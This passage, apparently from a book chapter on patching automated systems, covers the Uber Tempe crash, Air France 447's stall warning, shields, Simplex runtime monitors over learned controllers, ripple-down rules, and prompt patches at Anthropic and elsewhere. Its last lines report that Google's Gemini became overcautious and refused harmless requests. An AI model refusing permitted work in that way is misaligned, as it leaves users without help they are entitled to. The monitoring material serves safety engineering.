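Uber used a delay of this kind in its self-driving test cars. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of the cars struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes how the rule worked.

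The rule took effect when the car could avoid a collision only by braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 70 percent of the acceleration due to gravity, or by changing its braking very abruptly. The system then started "action suppression", holding back the brakes for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The human operator could also take over during that second, but heard no alert when it began. Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms could make the car swerve or brake violently when it didn't need to.

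Under a second rule, the car then braked if braking within the system's limits could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, the system sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, instead of braking as hard as it could to make the impact less severe. Uber built both rules into its emergency design, so they may not have been patches for any single incident, but they are the same kind of override rule as the shutdown ban.

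The worry about false alarms was reasonable, because needless hard braking can cause a crash, particularly if another car is close behind. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars were in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not attribute those collisions to false alarms, but a false alarm could cause the same kind of collision.

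The table follows the last seconds before the impact. The car used radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification of the pedestrian | What the system predicted or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Radar detected her, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Predicted that she would stay still |
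| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Predicted that she would stay still |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switched between vehicle and unknown object | Switched between staying still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Predicted that she would stay still |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Found her partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Found her fully in the car's path and began action suppression |
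| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Ended suppression, sounded the alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | None recorded | Operator took the steering wheel |

The system detected the woman more than five seconds before the impact but identified the emergency only in the last 1.2 seconds. Two other design choices explain most of that gap. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was moving across the road. It also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's own operators said they regularly encountered them.

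The one-second delay then used up most of the remaining time, but removing it alone might not have changed much. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when suppression began. If it had immediately braked at 7 metres per second squared, it would have hit her at roughly 18 mph instead of 39. But the system also limited how quickly braking could build up, so reaching full force took more than a second. With that limit, a rough calculation gives an impact speed of 30 to 35 mph. Uber later quadrupled the limit, which would have lowered the impact speed to 20 to 25 mph.

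Several rules, each meant to keep the car from braking too abruptly, together left it almost no way to brake in a real emergency. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing an action may be reasonable in an experimental system expected to produce false alarms. It was more critical of combining that suppression with the rule against braking when it could only soften an impact, and found that the combination had increased the risk of testing on public roads.

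The Volvo that Uber had modified also came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system switched both off whenever it was driving. Uber and Volvo said that the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the brake module had no way to decide between conflicting commands from the two systems. Uber resolved this conflict between rules by removing one of them.

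Volvo simulated how its system would have responded, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. Automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so these results are probably somewhat optimistic. In a physical test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, a standard car of the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed sharply before hitting it.

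The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. While the car was moving, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

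The board also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and a failure to guard against the inattention that automation encourages. It said all three came from an inadequate safety culture. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The board found that the pedestrian also contributed by crossing outside a crosswalk with drugs in her blood, and that Arizona's transport department contributed by not supervising automated testing sufficiently.

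The delay and the operator's inattention made each other worse. Uber relied on the operator to step in during the one-second suppression, but the system gave her no information until the second was over. A delay like this is justified only as far as there is evidence that someone will use it to intervene.

Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed nine months later. By then it had arranged for Volvo's emergency braking to stay on, changed the frequency of its own radars and enabled the brake module to prioritise commands. It also shortened the suppression period in steps, watching for side effects, before removing it. The company reported no increase in false alarms. But it was testing at no more than 25 mph, on a one-mile loop, while the limit at the time of the crash had been 45 mph. Slower driving leaves more time to identify an object, so this result does not show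 that the suppression period had been unnecessary at the higher speed.

In simulation, a later version of the software recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped in time. That version kept an object's history when it reclassified the object, and it accounted for people crossing outside crosswalks. Better recognition would therefore have helped far more than removing the delay.

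### The stall warning on Air France 447

Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. The Airbus A330's stall warning, including the relevant rule, was engineered rather than learned. The case is still useful because investigators recovered the flight recorders and could trace the rule's effects almost second by second.

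A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when air meets it at too steep an angle. The A330's stall warning sounds when this angle, called the angle of attack, passes a threshold. But the sensors that measure it need enough airflow to work. If all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle readings as invalid and the warning stops. This rule is meant "especially to prevent spurious warnings", according to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French air accident investigation agency.

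The rule's condition covers two different situations. A low airspeed reading may mean that the angle sensors have too little airflow to be trusted. It may also mean that the aircraft is deep in a stall, when the pilots most need the warning, and is falling with its nose up so that the airspeed probes read far too low.

Flight 447 reached that situation in under two minutes. The autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000 while losing speed. At 2:10:51 the stall warning began to sound, and it continued without a break for 54 seconds. It stopped just after the captain had returned from a rest break, because the measured speeds had become too low. By then the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute, with an angle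 of attack over 40 degrees.

To recover from a stall, a pilot has to lower the nose. When the pilot did so, the angle of attack fell, the measurements became valid again and the warning restarted. The BEA found that he responded at least twice by pulling the nose up, which lowered the measured speed and silenced the warning. The agency thought this may have made it considerably harder for the captain to understand what was happening.

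The rule did not cause the stall, however. The crew had already failed to respond to nearly a minute of continuous warning, and the BEA judged that it was doubtless too late to recover control by the time the captain returned. The causes it listed include the inconsistent speed readings, the pilots' handling of the aircraft and their failure to recognise the stall. It also found that pilots had little training in stalls at high altitude, and that other crews tended to dismiss brief stall warnings as false.

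The rule had also taken effect earlier, when there was still time to recover. A few seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the pilot's inputs should have kept the warning sounding for several seconds, but it sounded only briefly because icing had pushed some of the measured speeds below 60 knots. The cut-off may have made a genuine warning seem false.

The BEA recommended that the European regulator require a review of how the stall warning works when measured speeds are very low. Simply deleting the cut-off would force the computers to use angle readings that may be wrong. One possible improvement is to use other evidence, such as altitude and rate of descent, to distinguish an aircraft with too little airflow over its sensors from one that is falling. The equivalent in the plant is to add a vibration reading to a rule that uses only demand.

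In 2023 a lower court acquitted Airbus and Air France over the crash. Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports that the court found some errors but no indisputable causal link to the accident. In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal reversed that decision and convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). In the court's view, the companies should have dealt sooner with known risks, including icing of the speed probes and inadequate pilot training, according to Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash*. Both companies said they would appeal to France's highest court, according to Newswav's *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter*.

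### When an override is the right fix

Overrides are quick to add, and a crude rule like Google's block on the gorilla label may be much better than nothing while a slower repair is under way.

People can also read a rule and see what it does. Investigators of the Tempe crash could state exactly when Uber's system would suppress braking and for how long, and they could criticise that choice. They could also list each classification the software gave the pedestrian, but explaining why a learned classifier switches between "vehicle" and "bicycle" is much harder. A readable rule is easier to correct, as long as someone checks the cases it covers as well as its wording.

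A rule always fires when its condition is met. Retraining might cut needless shutdowns at high demand from 24 to 3, but some could still occur. If an action must never happen under a condition the system can measure reliably, a rule gives a much stronger guarantee than training does.

Schauer argued that a rule, though sometimes wrong, may still give fewer wrong results than case-by-case judgement if the people judging are unreliable. The plant controller is unreliable at high demand, when 24 of its 30 shutdowns are needless. The ban is still a bad idea because the other six are worth so much.

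With different costs, the same formula can strongly favour a ban. Suppose a rule stops machinery from starting while a maintenance hatch is open. A start with a worker inside costs 5 million, and delaying a harmless start costs 10,000. The rule is worth having if fewer than 99.8 percent of the starts it blocks would have been harmless. If one blocked start in a hundred would have injured someone, the rule saves 5 million for every 990,000 it costs. Rules like this work well because the system rarely needs the blocked action while the condition holds, and can usually wait for it.

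The A330 had an override of this kind. In normal operation, its flight computers limit the angle of attack to a value below the stall. The BEA notes that when this protection works, the aircraft cannot stall even if the pilot holds the stick all the way back. The rule overrides the pilot's command in a situation where obeying it is almost never right. But on flight 447, the protection switched off at the start of the emergency because the computers detected inconsistent speed readings. An override fires reliably only when the sensors detect its condition, and the sensors may fail in the same emergency that makes the override necessary.

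## Building a rule layer that keeps a safe action available

Conflicting rules can stop a system from acting. In Howard's example, a robot keeps planning but never moves because a safety monitor forbids slightly risky squares, a timer penalises detours and an energy manager discourages starting from rest. Engineers can rule out such deadlocks before release by computing a shield from a model of the system instead of writing rules one at a time.

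*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applies shields to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The paper treats safety as a game in which the system picks an action and the environment then picks the worst outcome the model allows. The system loses as soon as it reaches a state from which the environment can force an accident, even if the accident comes much later. For example, a car heading for a cliff has to brake while it still has room to stop, so a rule that brakes only at the edge acts too late.

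### Computing the safe states

The engineers first list the states the system can be in, the actions available in each state and every state that could follow each action. They also mark the states that must never occur. They then compute W, the largest set of states in which some action keeps every possible successor inside W. The definition sounds circular, but a short procedure finds the set:

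1. Start with every state that isn't marked as forbidden.
2. Remove each state in which every action could lead outside the current set.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing more drops out. The remaining states are W.

The shield allows an action in a state only if all its possible successors are in W.

Suppose the plant has five temperature levels, and level 5 destroys the machinery. At each step the controller chooses full load, half load or shutdown. The table gives the levels that could follow.

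| Current level | Full load | Half load | Shut down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 or 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 or 4 | 3 or 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 or 5 | 4 or 5 | 3 |

Shutting down never leads to level 5, so levels 1 to 4 all stay in W. The shield allows any action at levels 1 to 3 and only a shutdown at level 4.

Now the engineers add the ban on shutdowns at high demand, which also forbids keeping an idle plant off. Each level becomes two states, one for normal demand and one for high demand, and demand may change at any step. The procedure removes three states, one in each pass:

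- Level 4 at high demand: running could lead to level 5, and the ban has removed the only safe action.
- Level 3 at high demand: running could lead to level 4 while demand stays high.
- Level 4 at normal demand: the plant can still shut down, but that only brings it to level 3, and demand may have risen by then.

A fourth pass removes nothing. The new shield would allow these actions:

| Level | Before the ban | After the ban, normal demand | After the ban, high demand |
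|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any | Any | Full or half load |
| 2 | Any | Half load or shut down | Half load |
| 3 | Any | Shut down | None |
| 4 | Shut down | None | None |

The engineers learn that the patch is bad without waiting for a fault at high demand. They also learn that this ban, meant to prevent lost production, would reduce production. A plant that has to avoid the three lost states can no longer run at full load at level 2.

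They can use the same calculation to find a better patch. If the ban applies only at levels 1 to 3, the plant can still shut down at level 4, and W keeps all its states.

By definition, every state in W has an action that leads only to states in W. The shield therefore guarantees that a plant starting in W always has a safe action, provided the model is right. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if some environment that fits the model could then cause an accident whatever the system did next.

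One published example is a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Water flows in at up to 2 litres per second while a valve is open, and the valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds. Opening it could add 6 litres before it can close again, so the rule layer, called a shield, forbids opening it above 93 litres. An engineer writing the rule by hand might have set the limit at 99 litres, which would be too high to prevent an overflow. The model had 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

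A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can check the learner's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. The second kind works with a trained policy, so engineers can add it as a patch. If the policy ranks its actions, the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one. That action may still be bad for production, but it can't lead to a state classed as lost in the model, whereas the policy's second choice under a hand-written ban can.

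Real systems have far more states. Ten measurements with five levels each give almost 10 million combinations. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) avoids listing them all by looking only a limited number of steps ahead from the current state. In a two-player version of the game Snake, looking 17 steps ahead took less than a second, but the time grew exponentially with the number of steps. The paper's shield blocks actions whose probability of causing a collision exceeds a threshold, because in many systems every action carries some risk and a worst-case calculation would forbid them all. If every action exceeds the threshold, the shield allows the safest one.

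### Simplex: handing control to a simpler controller

A Simplex design pairs a complex controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple, verified one, and a monitor decides which is in charge. The design doesn't need to classify every action in every state. Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* illustrates the principle with a sorting program. A fast, unverified program is allowed to rearrange a list but not change its items, and a checker tests whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow, verified program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct, however bad the fast program is.

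In a plant or an aircraft, a monitor often can't determine whether a command is correct. Sha proposes checking only whether the command could take the system beyond what the simple backup controller can handle. The Boeing 777 works roughly this way. Its backup uses control laws from the older 747, and its more sophisticated normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range the backup can fly.

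The switching condition therefore has to guarantee that the simple controller takes over in time. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the simple controller, starting there, can keep the system in recoverable states from then on. At each check, the monitor has to switch to the simple controller if the system could otherwise leave the recoverable states before the next check.

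Suppose the plant suffers damage at 100 degrees, and its temperature can rise another 6 degrees after a shutdown because of stored heat. The simple controller, which shuts the plant down, can prevent damage if it takes over below 94 degrees. If the monitor checks once a minute and the temperature can rise 3 degrees in that time, the monitor has to switch to the simple controller at 91. If the thermometer may also read 1 degree too low, it has to switch at 90. With a threshold of 95, the plant could be at almost 98 degrees when the monitor acts, and could peak near 104.

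A threshold that is too low is safe but wasteful, because the crude controller runs the plant much of the time. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) notes that quick switching checks become conservative when engineers have proved only a small region safe. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers also have to design the switching condition for each use.

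Sha also requires that faults in the complex controller not corrupt the simple one or the monitor, and that the simple controller always run on time. Uber had switched off the Volvo's emergency braking, so it could not have met the second requirement.

In some designs, the fallback needs no advance verification. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes systems that simulate the fallback's next moves while running and can always return to the last trajectory found safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that run-time checks can replace advance verification. In its tests, groups of simulated F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks flew without colliding, even though the networks occasionally produced unsafe commands.

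In the traditional design, the simple controller stays in charge permanently after a switch. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added a way to return control to the complex controller and to retrain it after it issues unsafe commands. Retraining can cause regressions, but here the monitor can still catch the unsafe ones.

### Ripple-down rules: attaching a correction to the rule that misfired

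Shields and Simplex designs need a model of how the system behaves over time, while ripple-down rules need only an expert and a supply of cases. Paul Compton and R. Jansen developed ripple-down rules after struggling to maintain Garvan ES1, a 1980s system that added clinical comments to laboratory reports. They explained the reasoning behind the method in a 1990 paper.

*Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) illustrates the method with animals. One rule classifies anything that croaks as a frog. When the system calls a toad a frog, the expert attaches an exception to the rule instead of editing it. The exception uses a feature that the toad has and the original frog lacks, such as short back legs. The system stores the toad with the exception as its cornerstone case, the case that prompted the change. After each later change, the system checks that it still classifies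 the cornerstone cases correctly.

In the plant, the default could be to do whatever the controller selects. The first correction might be to keep running if demand is high, with the needless shutdown as its cornerstone case. After the plant keeps running through a real fault, the engineers add an exception to that rule to shut down if sensor B reads above 5. Sensor B read 2 in the cornerstone case, so the original fix still works. The exception also can't change anything at normal demand, because the system checks it only when the high-demand rule has fired.

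The method therefore protects the stored cases and all cases that never reach the corrected rule, but not cases that reached the rule, got the right answer and left no record. If sensor B fails and reads 7 on a healthy plant at high demand, the exception brings back a needless shutdown. The check also wouldn't have caught the original ban, so a real fault had to be missed before anyone corrected the rule.

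This is tolerable when an expert reviews the output before anyone acts on it, as in a pathology laboratory. Richards reports that one commercial system, Labwizard, had processed about 30 million patient reports. Adding a rule took an expert about a minute, even in systems with thousands of rules. These figures show that the rules stay easy to maintain, but they don't measure how often the output is wrong.

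In versions that allow several conclusions per case, one case can also need several corrections. A spotted toad, for example, might trigger both a frog rule and an over-general rule that classifies anything with black spots as a leopard, and each rule would then need its own exception. Richards cites studies in which two or three corrections were usually enough. Nested versions, in which one rule's conclusion serves as a condition in other rules, lose some of the protection because a local change can alter conclusions elsewhere.

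*Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* proposes that a system should cover the gap left by unseen cases by recognising when a case is beyond its competence and asking for help. One early version recorded the range of features seen with each conclusion and warned the pathologist when a case fell outside that range. The warnings needed filters, for instance to stop the system from checking a value related to ovulation when the patient was male.

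*Paul Compton's home page* describes using ripple-down rules as a wrapper around another system, which may have learned from data. The other system's answer stands unless a rule overrides it. This makes them a practical way to organise override rules on a learned classifier, as long as someone catches the first error of each kind before it does harm.

### Recent results with learned controllers

A safety layer doesn't have to make a system worse at its job, though engineers often assume it must. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*. They extend W to systems with continuously varying states, and their filter replaces an action only if that action could take the system out of W. The learning algorithm treats the filter as part of the environment. The best policy it can learn there, running behind the same filter, earns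 as much in the long run as the best possible safe policy.

In tests on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks, the filtered systems committed no violations during training and ended up performing at least as well as unfiltered ones. But the theorem assumes that the filter is perfect and that the system starts inside W. A filter that blocks more than necessary can also still reduce performance.

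Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, tested an imperfect safety filter on a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints. They trained one network to estimate the worst harm that would follow each action, assuming the best possible actions afterwards. A second network changes the robot's commands as little as possible while keeping that estimate acceptable. In a walking task with a region the robot had to avoid, the safety rate was 99.95 percent, and the robot kept 97 percent of the reward it earned without the filter. Because the filter is learned, these results do not guarantee safety.

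Another of their tests covers pushes so strong that every available action leads to a violation, a case that a plain list of safe actions can't handle. The filter then favours the action with the least predicted harm. In the test, the robot learned to give up its balance and fall away from the protected region.

A system can also have a low violation rate because its shield, rather than its learned policy, is choosing all the actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) reports perfect safety and the full reward of 200 on a pole-balancing task, where a method that penalised violations reached 91 percent safety and a reward of 188. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the same shield was also perfectly safe, but it intervened at every step, so the backup controller was running the robot and the learned policy contributed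 nothing. Tests of a shield should therefore record how often it intervenes. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) reports a similar measure, the share of actions each shield still allows.

Reward alone can also make an unsafe agent look acceptable. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents trained in a simulated grid with lava. An agent without a shield reached a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training. Shielded agents earned high rewards early and committed few violations.

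If the safety layer is separate, developers can also improve the policy without rebuilding the layer. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) applied the same safety filter to a strong and a weak robot policy in a task where the robot could spill the contents of a bag. The filter didn't override the strong policy unnecessarily.

### Wrong models, wrong readings and dependence

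A single wrong entry in the model can void all of these guarantees. Suppose that, because of stored heat, a shutdown at level 4 could still lead to level 5. Level 4 is then no longer in W, and the correct shield has to shut the plant down at level 3. The shield built from the original table allows full load at level 3, and once the plant reaches level 4, no action is certain to save the machinery.

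The model can also leave out a danger. The narrower ban, which applies only at levels 1 to 3, passed the calculation because the model includes only temperature and demand. The ban would still block a shutdown if a bearing cracked while the plant was cool.

Alshiekh and colleagues concede that their method needs an approximate model of the environment, but argue that nobody can tell which actions are unsafe without one. A less obvious weakness is that if the environment does something the model excludes, the design counts the shield's task as complete, and the shield allows every action from then on. Engineers who use a shield should treat such an event as an alarm and switch to a fallback.

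Estimating the model from data introduces errors too. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), shields that used the single most likely model often missed the required level of safety when data were scarce. Shields that allowed for every model consistent with the data met the requirement but earned less reward, though the gap shrank as data accumulated. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) points out that errors can also make a shield so strict that it blocks the best safe action.

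Replacing a faulty shield with a better one is itself a patch. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a shield that kept learning its model, repeating the experiments 100 times per configuration. In most environments, this shield led to about as many violations as one built from the true model. But the reward dropped after the first update and recovered only as the policy adapted to the new rules.

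Even a correct model doesn't help if perception fails before the system consults the rule. Alshiekh and colleagues tested one shield on the Atari game *Seaquest*, in which a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. The learner had only the screen images, while the shield read the depth and oxygen directly from the simulator. This showed that the shield's logic worked, but real equipment has no such perfect source of data. A shield in Uber's test car would have acted on the software's misclassifications of the pedestrian.

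If engineers know how large the sensor error can be, they can allow only the actions that are safe in every state the reading might represent. If the plant's temperature reading can be off by one level, a reading of 3 might mean level 4, so the shield has to shut the plant down at 3 even when the reading is right.

A policy trained behind a shield may also come to depend on it. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* trained Snake players with and without shields, then had each play 1,000 games with a strict shield and 1,000 without one. Some of the training shields penalised the player for each action they blocked.

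| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Permissive shield with penalties | 741 | 925 |

All the players did about equally well with the shield on, but those that had trained behind one did much worse without it, because the shield had prevented the collisions that teach a player to be careful. Penalties for blocked actions narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

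Adding a shield to an existing policy doesn't cause this dependence, since the policy has already learned without it. But Oh and colleagues recommend training with the shield, because a policy trained without it may keep attempting unsafe actions and trigger constant overrides. Engineers who follow this advice get a better-performing system, but if the shield fails or someone removes it, the policy may be more dangerous than one that never had a shield.

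*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) suggests applying the shield with a probability that falls over time, so that the policy gradually experiences the consequences of its own choices. The proposal is for cases where an occasional violation is unfortunate but not dangerous. For a plant that could destroy its turbine, this phase-out would have to happen in a simulator.

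## Adding an instruction to a language model's prompt

Engineers can patch a language model by adding a sentence to its system prompt. The change takes minutes and leaves the weights alone, but it offers none of the guarantees of a shield or even of a simple override rule. Code enforces an override rule whenever its condition holds, whereas the effect of a prompt instruction depends on how the model interprets it and when the model follows it.

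Suppose the plant's operators use a language model that reads the sensor data and recommends what to do. It keeps recommending needless shutdowns at busy times, so the engineers add the line "Do not recommend a shutdown when demand is high" to its prompt. An override rule would have required a numerical threshold for high demand, and would have deleted every shutdown recommendation above that threshold and changed nothing else. With the prompt line, what counts as high depends on the model's interpretation, and the model may still occasionally recommend a needless shutdown. It also weighs the line against its other instructions, so it may still recommend a shutdown during a real fault because another line tells it to protect the staff. It may also apply the line where the engineers didn't intend, for instance by playing down a worrying vibration reading at normal demand because the line seems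 to discourage shutdowns in general.

The model can make exceptions to an instruction, which is an advantage. The ban in code blocked all six needed shutdowns at high demand, while a sensible model might allow most of them. But the engineers can no longer list the cases the patch affects. With the ban, they could count those cases by searching the logs for hours of high demand. The model reads the prompt line before every recommendation, so any recommendation could change.

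This reach means that a small side effect can outweigh a large benefit. Let f be the share of requests that show the failure, g the share of those that the line fixes, and h the share of all other requests that it breaks. If every mistake costs the same and the other requests were all right before, the line helps only if

f × g > (1 − f) × h

If 2 percent of requests show the failure and an added instruction fixes 90 percent of them, the instruction must break less than 0.018 / 0.98, or about 1.8 percent, of the other requests to fix more than it breaks. An instruction that breaks 2 percent of the other requests fails this condition, but it still has a 36 percent chance of passing 50 tests drawn at random from those requests without an error.

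### A length limit in Claude Code

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a prompt patch that had a side effect. It was preparing Claude Code, its coding agent, for a new model called Opus 4.7, which tended to be wordy. By the company's account, the wordiness made the model smarter on hard problems. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes the line it added to the system prompt. The line limited the model to 25 words between tool calls (the steps in which an agent runs a command or edits a file) and to 100 words in final responses "unless the task requires more detail".

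Only the limit on final responses had an exception. An agent can use the text between tool calls to plan its next step, so a strict limit on that text may have removed useful planning along with the chatter. This is a guess, since Anthropic doesn't explain how the line caused the regression.

Anthropic tested the line for several weeks, found no regressions in the evaluations it ran, and released it with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. While investigating complaints about quality, its engineers ran further ablations, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, with a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

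Weeks of testing won't reveal a regression if none of the tests depends on what the patch removes. Even the right test can miss a drop of this size, because with 500 tasks and a pass rate of about 70 percent, two runs of an unchanged agent will often differ by 3 points by chance. Chance can also cause a false alarm when engineers search many evaluations for any drop, but that is less likely here because two models showed the same drop. Anthropic adds that the line caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, so testing it alone might have understated the effect.

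The patch also reached users of two older models, although the wordiness it was meant to fix was a quirk of Opus 4.7. Anthropic has since told its developers to apply model-specific changes only to the model they are meant for. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the prompt, and to release riskier changes gradually.

The length limits can't explain most of the complaints, because users had been reporting worse results since early March. Anthropic found two other causes, neither of them a prompt patch:

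| Change | Purpose | Kind of change | In effect (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | Shorter waits | Setting | 4 March to 7 April |
| Clearing old reasoning from idle sessions | Faster, cheaper restarts | Code, with a bug | 26 March to 10 April |
| Length limits | Less wordy output | Prompt line | 16 to 20 April |

Anthropic deliberately lowered the reasoning effort after internal tests showed slightly worse results but much less delay. It misjudged which of the two its users cared about. The second change was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The bug made it clear the reasoning again on every later turn, so the agent kept losing the reasoning behind its earlier choices. Human and automated code review missed the bug, as did several kinds of tests.

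The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline in the model. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, pointed out that the models themselves did not cause the problems. Anthropic calls the idle sessions a corner case, but Willison estimated that he prompted more in such sessions than in new ones.

### Patches to an agent's written instructions

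Anthropic reported the net effect of one line on one evaluation, which doesn't show how many tasks the line fixed and how many it broke. In *Trace2Skill*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted both for an agent that edits spreadsheets. The agent follows a skill, a written guide to one kind of work that it reads before it starts. The researchers ran the agent on 200 practice tasks, then had a language model study each run separately and propose patches to the skill. A typical patch was an instruction to recalculate formulas after writing them.

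One way to use such patches is to add the best one, test again and repeat. At each step, the researchers took the five patches with the most supporting runs, discarded any that lowered accuracy on 32 validation tasks, and added the one that helped most. At one step, 57 tasks went from fail to pass and 21 from pass to fail. At another, 26 went from fail to pass and 46 from pass to fail, a net loss of 20, even though the patch had seemed the best available. These counts probably cover the benchmark's 200 held-out tasks, which would make the negative flip rate at that step 23 percent.

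None of the selected patches was written in response to an evaluation task. Ni and colleagues inspected the tasks whose results changed and found that most of the newly passing ones involved the behaviour the patch addressed, while the newly failing ones were usually unrelated to it. An engineer who checked only the cases the patch obviously covered would therefore have missed most of the regressions.

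But some of these tasks would have flipped without any patch. A run often takes more than 30 turns, and small random differences add up. With the original skill, the scores of the larger of the study's two agents had a standard deviation of 8 points across three runs. A significance test on the flip counts helps separate a patch's effect from this noise, but engineers should also run the unpatched agent twice to see how many tasks flip on their own.

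The validation set of 32 tasks was also small enough for a harmful patch to pass by luck.

Ni and colleagues got better results by merging all the patches at once. A language model combined up to 32 patches at a time, then combined the results until a single update remained. It removed duplicates, resolved conflicts and favoured lessons that recurred across many runs. Adding the best patch each time raised the score for a few steps in two of three trials, but the score stayed below the merged skill's in all three.

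One reason is that each added patch broke some tasks while fixing others, so the gains largely cancelled out. Another is that the patches overlapped. In one trial, four of the ten patches that the step-by-step method chose dealt with formatting, data types or dates, and the later ones mostly repeated what the skill already contained. Merging combines such repeats into a single instruction and treats the repetition as evidence that the lesson is general. In one merged set of 323 patches, 55 percent supported the same advice on recalculating and checking formulas. Rare lessons, such as how to extract cell colours, went into separate reference files that the agent opens only when needed, so they are less likely to affect unrelated tasks.

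Merging all the patches can still let harmful ones through, so *Trace2Skill* also reports a search for the best subset of up to 15 patches, which allows 32,768 combinations. The search tried at most 54 of these, but each trial required building a new skill and running it on 32 tasks, or about 1,700 agent runs in all. The chosen subset raised the score on the held-out tasks from 65.83 to 69.83 percent. On four other measures, the change ranged from a loss of 0.07 points to a gain of 1.47. The 4-point gain is about as large as the normal variation between runs, so the search produced a modest improvement at best.

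A less demanding option is to check each patch separately before merging. *SkillCAT* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reruns the task that prompted each patch and keeps the patch only if the task now succeeds. With the smaller of two agents and the same human-written starting skill, this method averaged 59.04 percent across two benchmarks, against 31.85 for Trace2Skill. With the larger agent, it averaged 72.95 against 70.36. The check accounts for only part of the improvement, because the method also compares successful and failed runs of the same task and loads only the relevant parts of the skill. Rerunning the original task also can't detect the harm that Ni and colleagues found, because that harm occurred on other tasks.

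### Gemini's images and Grok's posts

In February 2024, Google paused its Gemini chatbot's ability to generate images of people, three weeks after launching it. Raghavan (2024) gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Image generators are known to sometimes show people of only one ethnicity when a user asks for, say, football players, so Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people. But Gemini also did so when the user asked for a specific kind of person or a historical setting in which a range was wrong.

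Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, named a second fault. Over time, the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests entirely.

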